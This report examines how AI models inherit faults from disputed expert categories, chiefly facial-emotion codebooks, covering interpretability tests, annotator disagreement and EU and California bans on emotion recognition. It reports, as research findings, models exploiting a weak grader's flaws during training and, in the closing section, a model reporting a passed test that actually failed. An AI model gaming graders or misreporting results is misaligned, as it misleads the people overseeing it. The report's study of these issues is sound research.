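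A student that couldn't detect pressed lips couldn't copy a mistake that depends on them. But a capable model can easily represent the rules in facial codebooks, which are short and describe visible movements, and developers train models such as TAG and Facial-R1 to write those rules out. The mathematics covers only students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, which excludes most fully trained neural networks. It therefore explains how errors can pass from teacher to student but can't predict how much a face-reading model would inherit.

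Comparing several teachers doesn't reveal a mistake they share. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which two teachers make exactly the same predictions but the truth differs. A student trained on the first teacher has a squared error 1 point higher than that teacher's in one world and 3 points lower in the other. Unlabelled data can't distinguish the two worlds, however much of it there is.

A few correct labels can help a developer choose how much weight to give each teacher. With m teachers, the developer has to determine at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student is. This is encouraging for tasks where correct labels are expensive but obtainable. For anger, another expert using the same list can't supply correct labels, and no one can if the category is unsound.

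Bias can also keep a student from outperforming its teacher when the original labels contain only random errors. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied teachers trained on data in which one group of examples is rare, such as cows outside pastures. A teacher trained on such data may confuse the animal with the background. If the rare group makes up the same share of the teacher's data and the student's data, their theory predicts that the student will outperform the teacher given enough labels. If the shares differ, the student may not outperform the teacher even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference. Training a teacher almost entirely on posed faces and then using it to label everyday videos would create such a mismatch.

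Liu and colleagues partly repaired the damage by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about. This improved results across ten pairs of models, but it depends on confidence indicating correctness. With a disputed codebook, the most confident labels may be those for faces that match the prototype perfectly, whatever the person felt. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites evidence that confidently wrong labels can make a student's training fail completely when the new data differ from the teacher's.

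A student's earlier training may not correct the labels either, since it often contains the same link between scowls and anger. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses a method that combines what a model has already learned with a weak teacher's labels, and concludes that if both are biased, combining them generally won't give the right answer, however much data there is. There is little reason to expect the two biases to cancel when both come from the same popular belief about faces.

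The problem is harder to notice on tasks with no checkable answers. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained one small model to write short stories and another to plan experiments in AI alignment. A larger model stood in for the human expert. The researchers measured each method's improvement as a percentage of the gain from training directly on the expert's scores.

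When a copy of the small model did the grading, training achieved 8% of the possible improvement for stories and 39% for experiment plans. The expert's scores then fell while the small grader's kept rising, because the models had learned to exploit the grader's weaknesses. Regularly retraining the grader on new written feedback from the expert achieved the full improvement with a third as many expert judgements for stories and a tenth as many for plans.

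Ye and Benton could tell when the small grader was misleading a model because they treated a second judge's opinion as the truth. For facial expressions, that judge would be the expert with the codebook. If the expert were wrong about lowered brows, a model that scored 100% would have learned the mistake as thoroughly as direct training could have taught it, and with far fewer labels.

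## Finding faults in a codebook by examining the model

Comparing a model's answers with an expert's can't reveal a mistake that both make. But the model may have learned distinctions that the codebook has no category for, and these can show up in its internal variables or in the cases it confuses. Such a mismatch gives developers a reason to recheck the codebook, although the fault may be in the model, the data or the tool they used to examine the model.

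### A hidden concept that rises with two opposites

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, propose a test for missing concepts. They introduce it with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distances from the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other, so he treats the two distances as opposites. But if he dives into the ocean, he gets closer to both. He has no concept of depth, so he can't see why his other two concepts aren't related in the way he expects. The researchers call a hidden concept like depth "frustrating".

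To look for one, they take the activations of a large pretrained model, meaning the list of numbers it computes for each input, and train three small models on them. A black-box model predicts the answer directly, without named concepts. A concept bottleneck model learns a direction in the activations for each concept in the codebook, so that inputs further along the direction have more of the concept. The third model is a sparse autoencoder, which has neither labels nor concept names. It has to reconstruct the activations from latents of its own by minimizing

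reconstruction error + λ × sum of the latents

The second term keeps most latents at zero for any one input, so each latent tends to respond to something specific that recurs in the data, such as an open mouth. Each latent also has a direction, which the researchers can compare with those of the known concepts.

The ordinary way to compare two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, but this treats all activations alike, including those that record the colour of the wall behind a face. Parisini and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by what affects the black-box model's answer. They compute

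F = average of p(1 − p) g gᵀ

where p is the probability the black-box model gives to one of two answers, and g lists how much the score behind p changes when each activation rises slightly. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model is undecided, and the average covers only inputs with p between 0.2 and 0.8. The similarity between directions u and v is then

uᵀFv / √(uᵀFu × vᵀFv)

which ranges from −1 to 1. If the colour of the wall never affects the answer, it no longer affects the similarity either.

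The test takes two known concepts and a latent, and multiplies the three pairwise similarities among them. If the product is negative, the latent frustrates the pair. For each latent that frustrates the pair, the test multiplies the latent's similarities to the two concepts and takes the absolute value. The pair's score is the largest of these values.

In an invented example, developers train the models to tell posed expressions from spontaneous ones, and their codebook contains "anger" and "happiness", which have a similarity of −0.4. One latent responds to the intensity of an expression, so it is high for both a furious scowl and a broad grin. Its similarity is 0.5 with anger and 0.4 with happiness. The product of the three similarities is negative (−0.08), so the test flags the latent, with a score of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If the latent had risen with anger and fallen with happiness, the product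 would have been positive and the test would not have flagged it.

A flag is weaker evidence than a contradiction would be. The term "frustration" comes from physics, where three neighbouring magnets that can point only up or down may be unable to satisfy all the forces between them. Directions in a model can point anywhere, so the three similarities in the example can all hold at once. They show only that "opposites" is an incomplete description of anger and happiness. The test is also least informative about the concepts a codebook contrasts most sharply, because the score for two concepts with a negative similarity z can't exceed (1 + z)/2. This limit is 0.3 in the example, and 0 for perfect opposites, since no direction can be similar to both.

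### From a round Earth to sarcastic headlines

Parisini and colleagues first tried the test on a simulated treasure hunt. The models predicted whether a treasure lay within a certain distance of a fixed point, using 64 activations that mixed depth and the two distances at random. The concept model was given only the two distances. On a flat Earth, depth is unrelated to either distance, so there should be no frustration. The table gives the average scores from 50 runs for each geometry.

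| Similarity | Flat Earth | Round Earth | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-weighted | 0.126 | 0.198 | 0.0054 |
| Ordinary | 0.049 | 0.045 | 0.118 |

(A supplementary table in the paper gives 0.0059 for the first p-value.)

Only the task-weighted score distinguished the two worlds. But it was well above zero on the flat Earth too, so a developer with no other score to compare it with would learn little from it.

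The round Earth example is also less clear than it seems. At any one depth, points farther from one pole are closer to the other, but the simulation included every depth down to the centre, and deep points are close to both poles. By the paper's formulas, the two distances therefore have a correlation of about +0.14. Both distances fall with depth, so the product of the three correlations is positive and the data as a whole has no frustration. The score depends on directions near the black-box model's decision boundary, where the pattern may differ, but it is not obvious what raised the score.

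A larger experiment used 600 artificial datasets, built so that the hidden concepts were unrelated to the known ones, consistent with the relationships among the known ones, or in conflict with those relationships.

| Hidden concepts | Task-weighted score | Concept model's accuracy | Black-box accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.016 | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| Consistent | 0.028 | 71.8% | 93.6% |
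| Frustrating | 0.037 | 69.9% | 93.6% |

Frustrating concepts gave the highest score and the least accurate concept model, although the task was no harder for the black-box model. But the score also rose when the hidden concepts were consistent with the known ones. A high score may therefore mean only that the codebook lacks something connected to its existing concepts, which would still be useful to know.

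The researchers then trained two concept models on real data for each of two tasks, one with a concept they knew to be frustrating and one without it.

| Task | Known concepts | Concept added | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic or serious headline | Positive sentiment, negative sentiment | Intensity | 0.045 → 0.005 | 72.8% → 80.5% |
| Gull or tern | White upperparts, gull-like shape | Solid wing pattern | 0.068 → 0.006 | 63.9% → 75.5% |

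The headlines have the same structure as the facial example, since intensity rises with both positive and negative sentiment. In both tasks, adding the missing concept changed how the model represented the two original concepts, which then conflicted less with the autoencoder's latents, as one would hope after repairing a codebook.

The evidence is thin, however. The fall in the score had a p-value of 0.0488 in both tasks, and the gains in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.058 and 0.097). The ten runs behind each figure shared most of their training data, so these p-values are probably too low. For the headlines, the typical fall was only 0.003, so a few runs produced most of the difference between the averages. The researchers also didn't test an irrelevant third concept, a control similar to FACR's scrambled graph, so some of the fall may come from simply having a third concept.

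A more basic limit is that the weighting depends on the labels. If annotators label every scowl as anger, any difference between angry people and people who are only concentrating won't affect the black-box model's answer, so it will have no weight in F and the test won't detect it. Developers who want to check a codebook should choose a task whose answers don't come from that codebook, such as predicting what a scowling person will do next.

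### Does the hidden concept exist, and what is it?

In the real tasks, Parisini and colleagues already knew which concept was missing. A developer checking a codebook would have only a flagged, unnamed latent, which might be an accident of how the autoencoder was trained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. In one test on Llama 3 8B, using autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, only 30% of the latents were shared between runs. They conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses. The frustration score depends on the single most extreme latent for each pair, and that latent may not appear in another training run.

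Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a partial answer. They found that latents that recur across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the output, while most unstable ones respond to rare, superficial patterns. But unstable latents can also reflect a structure that recurs. For example, one run might produce separate latents for intensity and pleasantness, and another might produce two different mixtures of them. The latents would not match, but both pairs would span the same two-dimensional space. A developer should therefore repeat the analysis several times and check for recurring spaces as well as recurring latents.

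Even with this instability, autoencoders may suit the search for missing concepts. *Position* (2025) argues that they have disappointed mainly on tasks with known concepts and are much more promising for discovering unknown ones. The model may also represent a missing concept without using it. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests concept models on artificial robots, so the researchers know that the missing concept is the shape of the feet. One type of model encoded the shape but made little use of it.

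The next step is to find out what the latent means. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) describes an automatic method that matches the latents of an image model to entries in a large vocabulary. The method works only if the vocabulary contains a suitable word. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines have different concepts, and argue that the two need new words to discuss those concepts.

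In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They added a made-up word to the model's vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent it, until prompts containing the word produced responses like those in 2,100 examples. Then they asked the model what the word meant. To check its explanation, they replaced the word in the prompt with the explanation and measured whether the model behaved the same way.

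Across seven traits, such as flattery and brevity, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's normal answers and the examples. Descriptions that a larger model compiled from Gemma's explanations closed 83%, and the best one-word synonyms closed 39%. The descriptions didn't always work. A word for answers that overuse "like" closed the whole gap, but its description closed only 32%.

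Some explanations reproduced a behaviour without helping people understand it. For a word trained on single-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the word also shortened answers from Google's larger Gemini models. The description for a word trained on incorrect answers recommended random words, refusals and spelling mistakes. That description closed 127% of the gap, presumably because almost any nonsense counts as a wrong answer.

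For a facial codebook, developers could collect faces for which a flagged latent is high, train a new word on them in a model that describes images, and ask the model to explain the word. They should then check whether human coders, given the explanation, pick out the same faces. Testing the explanation on another model would not be enough, since that model might respond to a word like "lack" that no coder would understand. It is uncertain how well this would work, and *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of the research on new words, acknowledges that nobody has established when models can describe what they have learned. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) extends the method by training the model to answer questions about what the new word means, but its purpose is to keep unwanted traits out of models during further training.

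### What a model's confusions reveal

Developers can also compare a model with a codebook without looking inside the model. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2024) uses the probabilities a model gives to different answers. It assumes that a model confuses things it treats as similar, and checks whether a human hierarchy groups those things together.

For each input, a program adds up the model's probabilities within each group of the hierarchy and measures the uncertainty before and after grouping. The measure is entropy,

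H = −Σ p log₂ p

which is 0 when the model is sure and grows as it spreads its probability over more options. Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. The effect of grouping depends on what the classes are (in the second row, I give the shark 60%).

| Classes | Entropy before | Entropy after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of tree | 1.37 | 0 | 100% |
| Shark, whale and dolphin | 1.37 | 0.97 | 29% |
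| Three classes from different groups | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0% |

In the first row, the model divides its probability only among species of tree. The other two rows could come from different faults. A model that confuses an elephant with a mushroom may have grouped them by their grey colour, which is a fault in the model. The hierarchy separates sharks from whales and dolphins because sharks are fish, but the three look much alike in 32-by-32-pixel photographs. This distinction is biologically correct, but a model can't learn it from these pictures, so Boggust and colleagues suggest either better data or a hierarchy based on appearance.

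They also found a clear fault in the hierarchy, which comes from the standard image dataset CIFAR-100. The dataset puts exactly five classes in every group, so it splits vehicles into two arbitrary groups. The model's confusions didn't follow that split.

A second case study examined older language models filling in people's occupations. The models often confused lawyers with painters, and the experts who examined the results suspected odd patterns in the training text but had not yet checked. In the third, which involved no model, four experts in medical coding compared the codes on 3,372 hospital records with the official disease hierarchy, ICD-9. They found too many "unspecified" codes, which could mean that hospital staff hadn't asked doctors for details or that the codebook made vague codes too convenient. The World Health Organization had made codes more specific in the next edition,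 ICD-10, which supports the second explanation. But it also means that the experts had found a known fault rather than predicted a new one.

Only seven experts took part in the case studies, and Boggust and colleagues didn't compare their method with any other. The method also depends on the model being uncertain. If a model trained on prototype labels assigns 99% probability to anger for the woman with the lowered brow and pressed lips, the method has no confusion to analyse.

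If the model is less certain, it may be mixing up categories that look alike, as with the shark and the whale. Suppose it gives her a 60% chance of being angry, 20% of being in pain and 20% of being confused. A hierarchy of feelings might put these in three separate groups, but published lists for all three include her lowered brow. The mismatch between the model and the hierarchy would show that the states look alike in a photograph, which is no reason to merge them in a theory of emotion.

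Agreement between a model and a codebook is just as ambiguous. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger Llama models organize emotion words more like a wheel that psychologists published in 1987. The models learned from text written by people who already use these words in similar ways, so the match is weak evidence that the wheel describes emotions correctly.

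### Codebook, model or data?

Researchers often assume that a mismatch is the model's fault, and sometimes they are right. Google DeepMind (2025) found that image models organize the visual world differently from people, and that bringing them closer to human judgements made them more robust and better at generalizing. Developers could use the same approach to test a codebook. If moving a model towards the codebook improves its performance on tasks unrelated to the codebook's labels, the model was probably at fault. If it only improves agreement with those labels, developers learn little about whether the model or the codebook was wrong.

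The next table applies several other checks to the invented latent for intensity.

| Check | Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the autoencoder from other starting values | Neither the latent nor a similar space returns | Autoencoder |
| Repeat the analysis with another pretrained model | Nothing like the latent appears | Original model |
| Use photographs from other sources and countries | The latent no longer rises with both emotions | Original data |
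| Compare the latent with what people report or do | It improves predictions based on the codebook | Codebook |

Each check can mislead. Two pretrained models may share a fault because they learned from similar data, as one of the experts in the study of occupations noted. If the original model has learned a useful distinction that the second model missed, the second check would wrongly count that distinction against the original model. Leakage can also make the comparison less clear, because the concept model's value for "anger" may already contain some information about intensity.

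Photographs from other countries are useful because a database can have its own conventions. *Convolutional neural networks reveal differences in action units of facial expressions* (Inagaki, Ito and colleagues, 2022) used neural networks to compare databases from different countries and found differences in the action units that distinguish their expressions. A model trained on one database could therefore disagree with a codebook merely because of how the people in that database posed.

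Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, went further by separating facial movements from the people who made them. They asked 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela to imitate expressions from 4,659 photographs and rate what each one conveyed, using 48 terms in the language of their survey. The researchers then trained a network to predict each country's average ratings from the imitations. Because many different people imitated each photograph, the network couldn't rely on the age, sex or surroundings of the person in the photograph. It also had no information on which words in different languages meant the same thing.

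The network found 28 distinct dimensions of expression, with strong evidence that 21 of them are universal. For twelve English terms, including "anger", "concentration" and "pain", the closest translations corresponded to the same expressions in all six countries. This is good evidence that a codebook with only six emotions lacks categories that people in many places use for faces. It is less helpful for deciding whether the woman is angry, because Brooks and colleagues measured what faces convey to others, not what the people in the original photographs felt. The 48 terms also came from the researchers, not the participants. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, a review, reports less universality, noting that East Asian participants often recognize the standard expressions of fear, surprise, anger and disgust less accurately than Western participants.

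Researchers can avoid relying on observers' judgements by measuring the person who has the emotion. Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020) did this in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization*, using brain scans, changes in the body and reports of experience. For each kind of data, they trained one program to predict emotion labels and used another to group the data by similarity without labels. If the labels mark natural categories, the groups should roughly match them.

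During the brain scans, 16 people listened to scenarios meant to make them feel happy, sad or afraid. The program trained with labels identified the intended emotion 46% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. But across all three datasets, the groups found without labels didn't match the emotion categories. Azari and colleagues had checked that their method could find categories in artificial brain data, even when the data was very noisy. Their result therefore suggests that successful prediction doesn't prove a category is natural.

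It doesn't prove that the categories are wrong, either. Azari and colleagues, who include Barrett, list other possible explanations, such as that the brain scans weren't sensitive enough or that each emotion has several patterns. A method without labels may also group the data by whatever varies most, which could be how vividly someone imagined a scenario. The researchers present the study as a demonstration and don't try to explain the disagreement.

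Reports of experience are most useful when researchers collect them with recordings of the face. The reaction videos in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* come close to what a frustration test would need. Developers could train the black-box model to predict what people said they felt, take the known concepts from a facial codebook, and check whether the same latents frustrate those concepts in every region. Self-reports have their own biases, so a latent that also predicted what people did next would be more convincing.

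## Ways to supervise with categories that may be wrong

A developer who suspects that a facial codebook is faulty has several ways to train a model using only part of it. Most of them would lower the model's score on existing benchmarks, because those benchmarks measure agreement with the disputed labels.

### Stop at the movements

The simplest option is to train the model on action units and leave the interpretation to someone who knows the situation. In Facial-R1's training, this would mean deleting the reward for the emotion label and ending each trace after the list of units. For the woman with the lowered brow and pressed lips, a trace that listed AU4 and AU24 would earn the full reward of 1, whatever she felt. If it also listed AU7, which isn't there, precision would fall to 2/3 and the reward to 0.8.

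Human coders agree well on facial movements, and a developer can later change how those movements are interpreted without retraining the part that detects them. European officials also distinguish between detecting a movement and interpreting it. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* explains that under the EU's AI Act, detecting a smile isn't emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy is.

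The drawback of training on facial movements is that most customers want to know the emotion. A manager who receives the report "lowered brow, pressed lips" will probably think of anger anyway. Training on movements avoids strengthening the link the model has already learned between scowls and anger but doesn't remove it, so the model may infer anger too.

### Keep the annotators' disagreement

If a developer does want emotion labels, the model can learn how annotators' answers are distributed. For each face, training minimizes

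loss = −Σ q log p

where q is the share of annotators who chose an emotion and p is the probability the model gives it. The loss is smallest when p equals q for every emotion.

Suppose ten annotators in each of two countries label the woman's face. In country A, six choose anger, two concentration and two confusion. In country B, two choose anger, five concentration and three confusion. The table shows what the model would learn to predict for her face from four versions of these answers.

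| Training target | Anger | Concentration | Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer overall | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All 20 answers | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Answers from country A | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Answers from country B | 20% | 50% | 30% |

The usual practice, taking a vote, gives "anger", although 12 of the 20 annotators chose something else. Pooling the answers is better, but the result describes neither country. If the model also receives the annotators' country as an input, it can learn the last two rows separately. It then predicts how people would label the face, for example that 60% of people in country A would call it angry, and anyone can check that prediction by asking more people there.

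*EmoNet-Face* recommends predicting distributions for this reason. Its developers attribute most of the disagreement in their data to ambiguous images, because agreement varies widely between emotions. But agreement would also vary if the experts understood some of the words differently. The same experts could rate the same faces again a month later. If they changed their answers, the disagreement would be mostly noise, but if each expert kept an answer the others rejected, it would be worth preserving.

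EmoNet-Face also reduced the disagreement it was meant to study. Annotators were told to follow detailed guidelines instead of relying only on intuition. For one of the training sets, up to three experts checked each image in turn, and it was removed from the positive examples as soon as one of them didn't see the target emotion. The first expert accepted 14,670 of 19,999 images, and the second accepted 11,018 of those. The third agreed about 82% of the time, so fewer than half of the original images remained.

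Measuring a distribution also takes many annotators. The main EmoNet-Face test set has four ratings per image. If half of all annotators would call a face angry, the share in a sample of four is typically off by 25 percentage points. Reducing this error to 5 points takes 100 annotators per image, or 100 from each culture if the labels record culture. Even a perfectly measured distribution would include any mistake the annotators share.

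### Teach rival codebooks without merging them

A developer who doesn't know which expert list is right can train on several and name the source each time. If a face's action units have been coded, a program can find the closest emotion on each list, so this method needs no emotion labels. The best evidence that a model can keep the lists apart is indirect. It comes from the algebra "tutor" that learned ten mistaken rules without relying on them.

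Systems that combine knowledge from several institutions tend to settle disagreements by keeping a single answer. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (Fenoglio, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for hospitals to train a shared concept model without exchanging images. Each hospital labels only some concepts and updates only the parts of the model that predict them. It can also send a graph with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each possible link between concepts. A central server adds up the confidences, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more data, and keeps the best-supported option for each pair of concepts.

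Suppose three laboratories use this method to decide whether a lowered brow should count towards anger, and none considers a link in the other direction.

| Laboratory | Weight | Confidence in the link | Confidence in no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weighted total | | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The shared model includes the link even though two of the three laboratories doubt it, and its users see no sign of the dispute. Fenoglio and colleagues designed this method to handle a hospital with little data or a hostile participant, and it is sensible for that purpose. But when the laboratories hold different theories, it favours the theory with the most photographs. The same system could instead treat "anger on Darwin's list" and "anger on Jack's list" as separate concepts, since it can add a concept without retraining everything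 else.

Rival lists can also share a mistake. All the lists compared in this report sort faces into emotions, so training a model on all of them might teach it that only the details of the emotion categories are disputed. Training should therefore also include a scheme without emotions, perhaps one based on actions, as many of the Himba descriptions were.

### Do more categories make truer ones?

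EmoNet-Face has 40 categories, including concentration, which is missing from the usual six. To create the list, the developers scanned the 946-page *Handbook of Emotions*, split the text into 500-word blocks and had GPT-4 extract nouns for emotions. This produced 170 terms, which psychologists and other researchers grouped into 40 clusters. The developers follow Barrett's theory that people construct emotions using concepts from their culture, and they don't claim their categories are universal.

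Adding the label "concentration" doesn't help the woman much, because experts don't agree on when to use it. Krippendorff's alpha for their ratings was 0.46 for anger and −0.02 for concentration. An expert can now label her expression correctly, but a second expert is no more likely than chance to agree. A model trained on these ratings would learn far more about what experts call anger than about concentration, the state most easily mistaken for it. The developers call the average agreement across all 40 categories moderate, although researchers more often describe a value that low as slight.

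Some of the added categories work better. Fatigue and pain, which are not among the six basic emotions, had alphas of 0.49 and 0.45 in the yes-or-no part of the data, about as high as the alpha for anger in the main test set. The comparison is rough because the two parts used different procedures, but it supports adding categories one at a time and keeping those that independent coders can recognize.

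Agreement alone wouldn't make the new categories correct. The developers generated the faces by prompting image models with the emotion words, for example by asking for a woman who "seems to experience triumph". An expert who recognizes triumph in the result is recognizing how an image model depicts triumph, which presumably comes from captioned photographs. Letting annotators write any word they like would avoid a fixed list at first, but someone would then have to decide whether words like "cross" and "annoyed" mean the same emotion. The researchers made similar decisions when they reduced 170 terms to 40.

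### Leave room for what nobody has named

Developers can also give a model unnamed variables alongside the named ones, as Espinosa Zarlenga did for bird species. The model is then less likely to encode extra information in its value for "scowl". Developers can estimate how much the codebook leaves out by switching off the unnamed variables and counting the answers that change. If many change, a search for frustrated concepts may help identify what is missing.

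The unnamed variables may bring back something the developer wanted to remove. *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with coloured shapes. The model should learn that an image is positive if it contains a green circle or a pink triangle, but every positive training image also contains a yellow square. The model has two variables for visual concepts and uses the first for the yellow square. If a user penalizes the first variable, the model can learn the yellow square again in the second. A face-reading model could relearn sex or skin colour in the same way if annotators' labels depended on them. Penalizing a variable by its position is therefore not enough, and it is hard to check what an unnamed variable represents.

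### Let the model say it cannot tell

With Facial-R1's all-or-nothing reward for the emotion label, a guess never costs anything. Suppose the model thinks there is a 50% chance that the dataset labels the woman angry. Answering "anger" earns 0.5 on average, and "cannot tell" would earn nothing. A different scheme gives 1 point for a match, takes away c points for a mistake and gives 0 for "cannot tell". The model then does best to name an emotion only if

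probability of a match > c / (1 + c)

With c = 3, the threshold is 75%. Answering "anger" would now lose a point on average (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3), so the model should decline. Its trace could include the missing movements and a note that seeing what she is looking at would help. Facial-R1's ban on words of doubt would have excluded most of that reasoning.

However, the probability in this formula is the chance of matching a label. If the annotators all follow a codebook that classifies the woman as angry, the model may assign a 95% probability to a match, and "anger" then scores 0.8 on average. The model would abstain only when annotators are unpredictable, which is a different problem from a faulty codebook.

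To teach a model that a face may be insufficient evidence, developers need examples in which "cannot tell" is the correct answer. They could film people who make nearly the same face in different situations, such as reading small print or having just been insulted. Training would reward "cannot tell" for close-ups of the face and an account of what happened for the full scenes. This requires some knowledge of the situations but not a correct emotion label for every face. Developers would also have to watch for a model that answers "cannot tell" too often, because that answer never loses points.

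Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to match their confidence to the evidence, even if this conflicts with the position of an official scientific body. Anthropic also considers it honest to answer within a framework that everyone understands to be assumed, such as by explaining what a religious teaching means to believers. OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec lists honesty and transparency among five values and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people want. Both approaches seem to allow a model to sort faces by Darwin's list when a user asks. But a model trained only on confident traces may fail to mention the dispute when a user asks what the woman feels.

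### The case for keeping a disputed codebook

The best argument for keeping the codebook despite these difficulties, rather than training only on pixels and outcomes, is that it gives people a way to check the model. Bontempelli and colleagues describe concepts as a vocabulary for communicating with the people who supervise a model. A supervisor who sees only "anger" can't tell which step went wrong, but if the model also outputs AU4 and AU24, she can see that it has the movements right and object to the conclusion.

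A model can have poor concepts or make mistakes in combining them, and these problems need different corrections. Bontempelli and colleagues suggest that a supervisor first check whether the model has enough good concepts to reach the right answer in the case at hand. If it does, she corrects how it combines them, and otherwise she corrects the concepts. The researchers define good concepts as sufficient to determine the answer, roughly independent of one another, meaningful and easy to interpret.

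A false theory can meet all four conditions. A physician who believed in the four humours could have found them meaningful and easy to interpret, and they would have been sufficient to predict what another such physician would write down. For cases in which the correct answer is poorly defined, Bontempelli and colleagues recommend replacing it with the best possible prediction of the label. For emotions, that means the annotators' most likely answer, so a supervisor following this advice would correct the model towards the annotators. In an extreme case, FACR's explanations remained largely faithful even when its developers scrambled the graph.

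The argument for a shared vocabulary is strongest for facial movements, because a supervisor can check them against the photograph. A supervisor who uses an emotion prototype to check a conclusion based on the same prototype will nearly always approve the conclusion. She would do better to label the prototype as an opinion and check it against what the person in the photograph says or does next.

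### Restrict the use instead

Lawmakers can forbid some uses of a model without restricting how it is trained. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as facial images and voices, in workplaces and educational institutions. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*.

The reasons are in the European Commission's *Recital 44*, an introductory paragraph that explains the law. In it, lawmakers express "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems, because expressions vary across cultures, across situations and even within one person. They list the main shortcomings as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability, which correspond to three of the four tests that Barrett and colleagues proposed. They add that workers and students have much less power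 than the people who would use the systems on them.

The second reason explains the scope of the ban better than the first. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that emotion recognition outside work and education remains legal but counts as high-risk. The railway program that alerts staff to angry passengers would be in this group, although it would read faces no better than a program that watches the staff. If it also recorded employees, the Commission's guidelines would require the railway to ensure it didn't track them.

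The ban has exceptions for medical and safety purposes, which the guidelines interpret narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve certified medical devices, and monitoring workers for stress or burnout doesn't qualify. Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. The guidelines also count hiring as part of the workplace and admissions as part of education.

The ban's boundaries depend on the names of categories, which is awkward when the categories are disputed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Act's definition of emotions includes anger but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The woman's lowered brow and pressed lips could be read as anger or pain. An employer's program that reported anger from these movements would be illegal. One that reported only the movements would be outside the ban, and one that reported pain might be too. The Forum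 also finds it unclear whether the ban covers products that infer emotions only as a secondary function, such as meeting transcription software.

The ban does not cover inferring emotions from written text. A school's AI tutor may therefore respond to a pupil who types that he is lost, but may not decide from his face that he is angry, and what he types is also better evidence than his expression.

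Opinions of the law differ. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* calls it a firm stance. Caso (2025), in *In the name of security (against science)*, objects that lawmakers expressed serious doubts about the science but banned the technology only in narrow settings, which he considers a reversal of the precautionary principle. The campaign group EPIC argued in its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* that emotion recognition as a whole is flawed because it relies on heavily criticized studies of universal expressions.

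Caso is right that scientific doubt can't justify treating a shop's employees and customers differently. But a law need not treat every use of a weak method alike, because an employee wrongly flagged as angry can lose her job, while a customer can usually leave. Unless certification requires separate evidence that a method works in clinics, the medical exception is harder to defend on scientific grounds, because a method that misreads employees' faces will also misread patients' faces.

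The ban was still in force in late 2026. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament approved a package of simplifications in June that kept the law's main provisions. The package had more effect on permitted uses. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that most high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. A company that adapts someone else's AI system to a high-risk use takes on a provider's duties, so a railway that turned a general-purpose model into an anger detector would probably take them on too.

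California passed a similar law on 30 September 2026. *AB 1883* (CalMatters, 2026) bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognize, infer or predict anyone's emotional state, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. The ban isn't limited to tools that use biometric data, so it may cover written messages, which the EU ban leaves out. But it applies only to employees, not to students, and exempts some aviation and defence work under federal rules. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a worker who takes patients' calls and whose hoarse voice caused her trouble with software that scored her empathy. The software had apparently treated her hoarseness as evidence of her attitude, much as a program might treat a lowered brow as evidence of anger.

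### Deception and scheming as expert categories

Alignment researchers also have codebooks, which they use to label an AI system's behaviour as deception or scheming. They then use the labels to train detectors and judge safety methods. The three levels of facial coding apply here too. A transcript may show that a model reported a passed test when the log recorded a failure, and someone labels this deception. The label doesn't establish whether the model had anything like an intention to mislead, and researchers can't settle that by asking the model.

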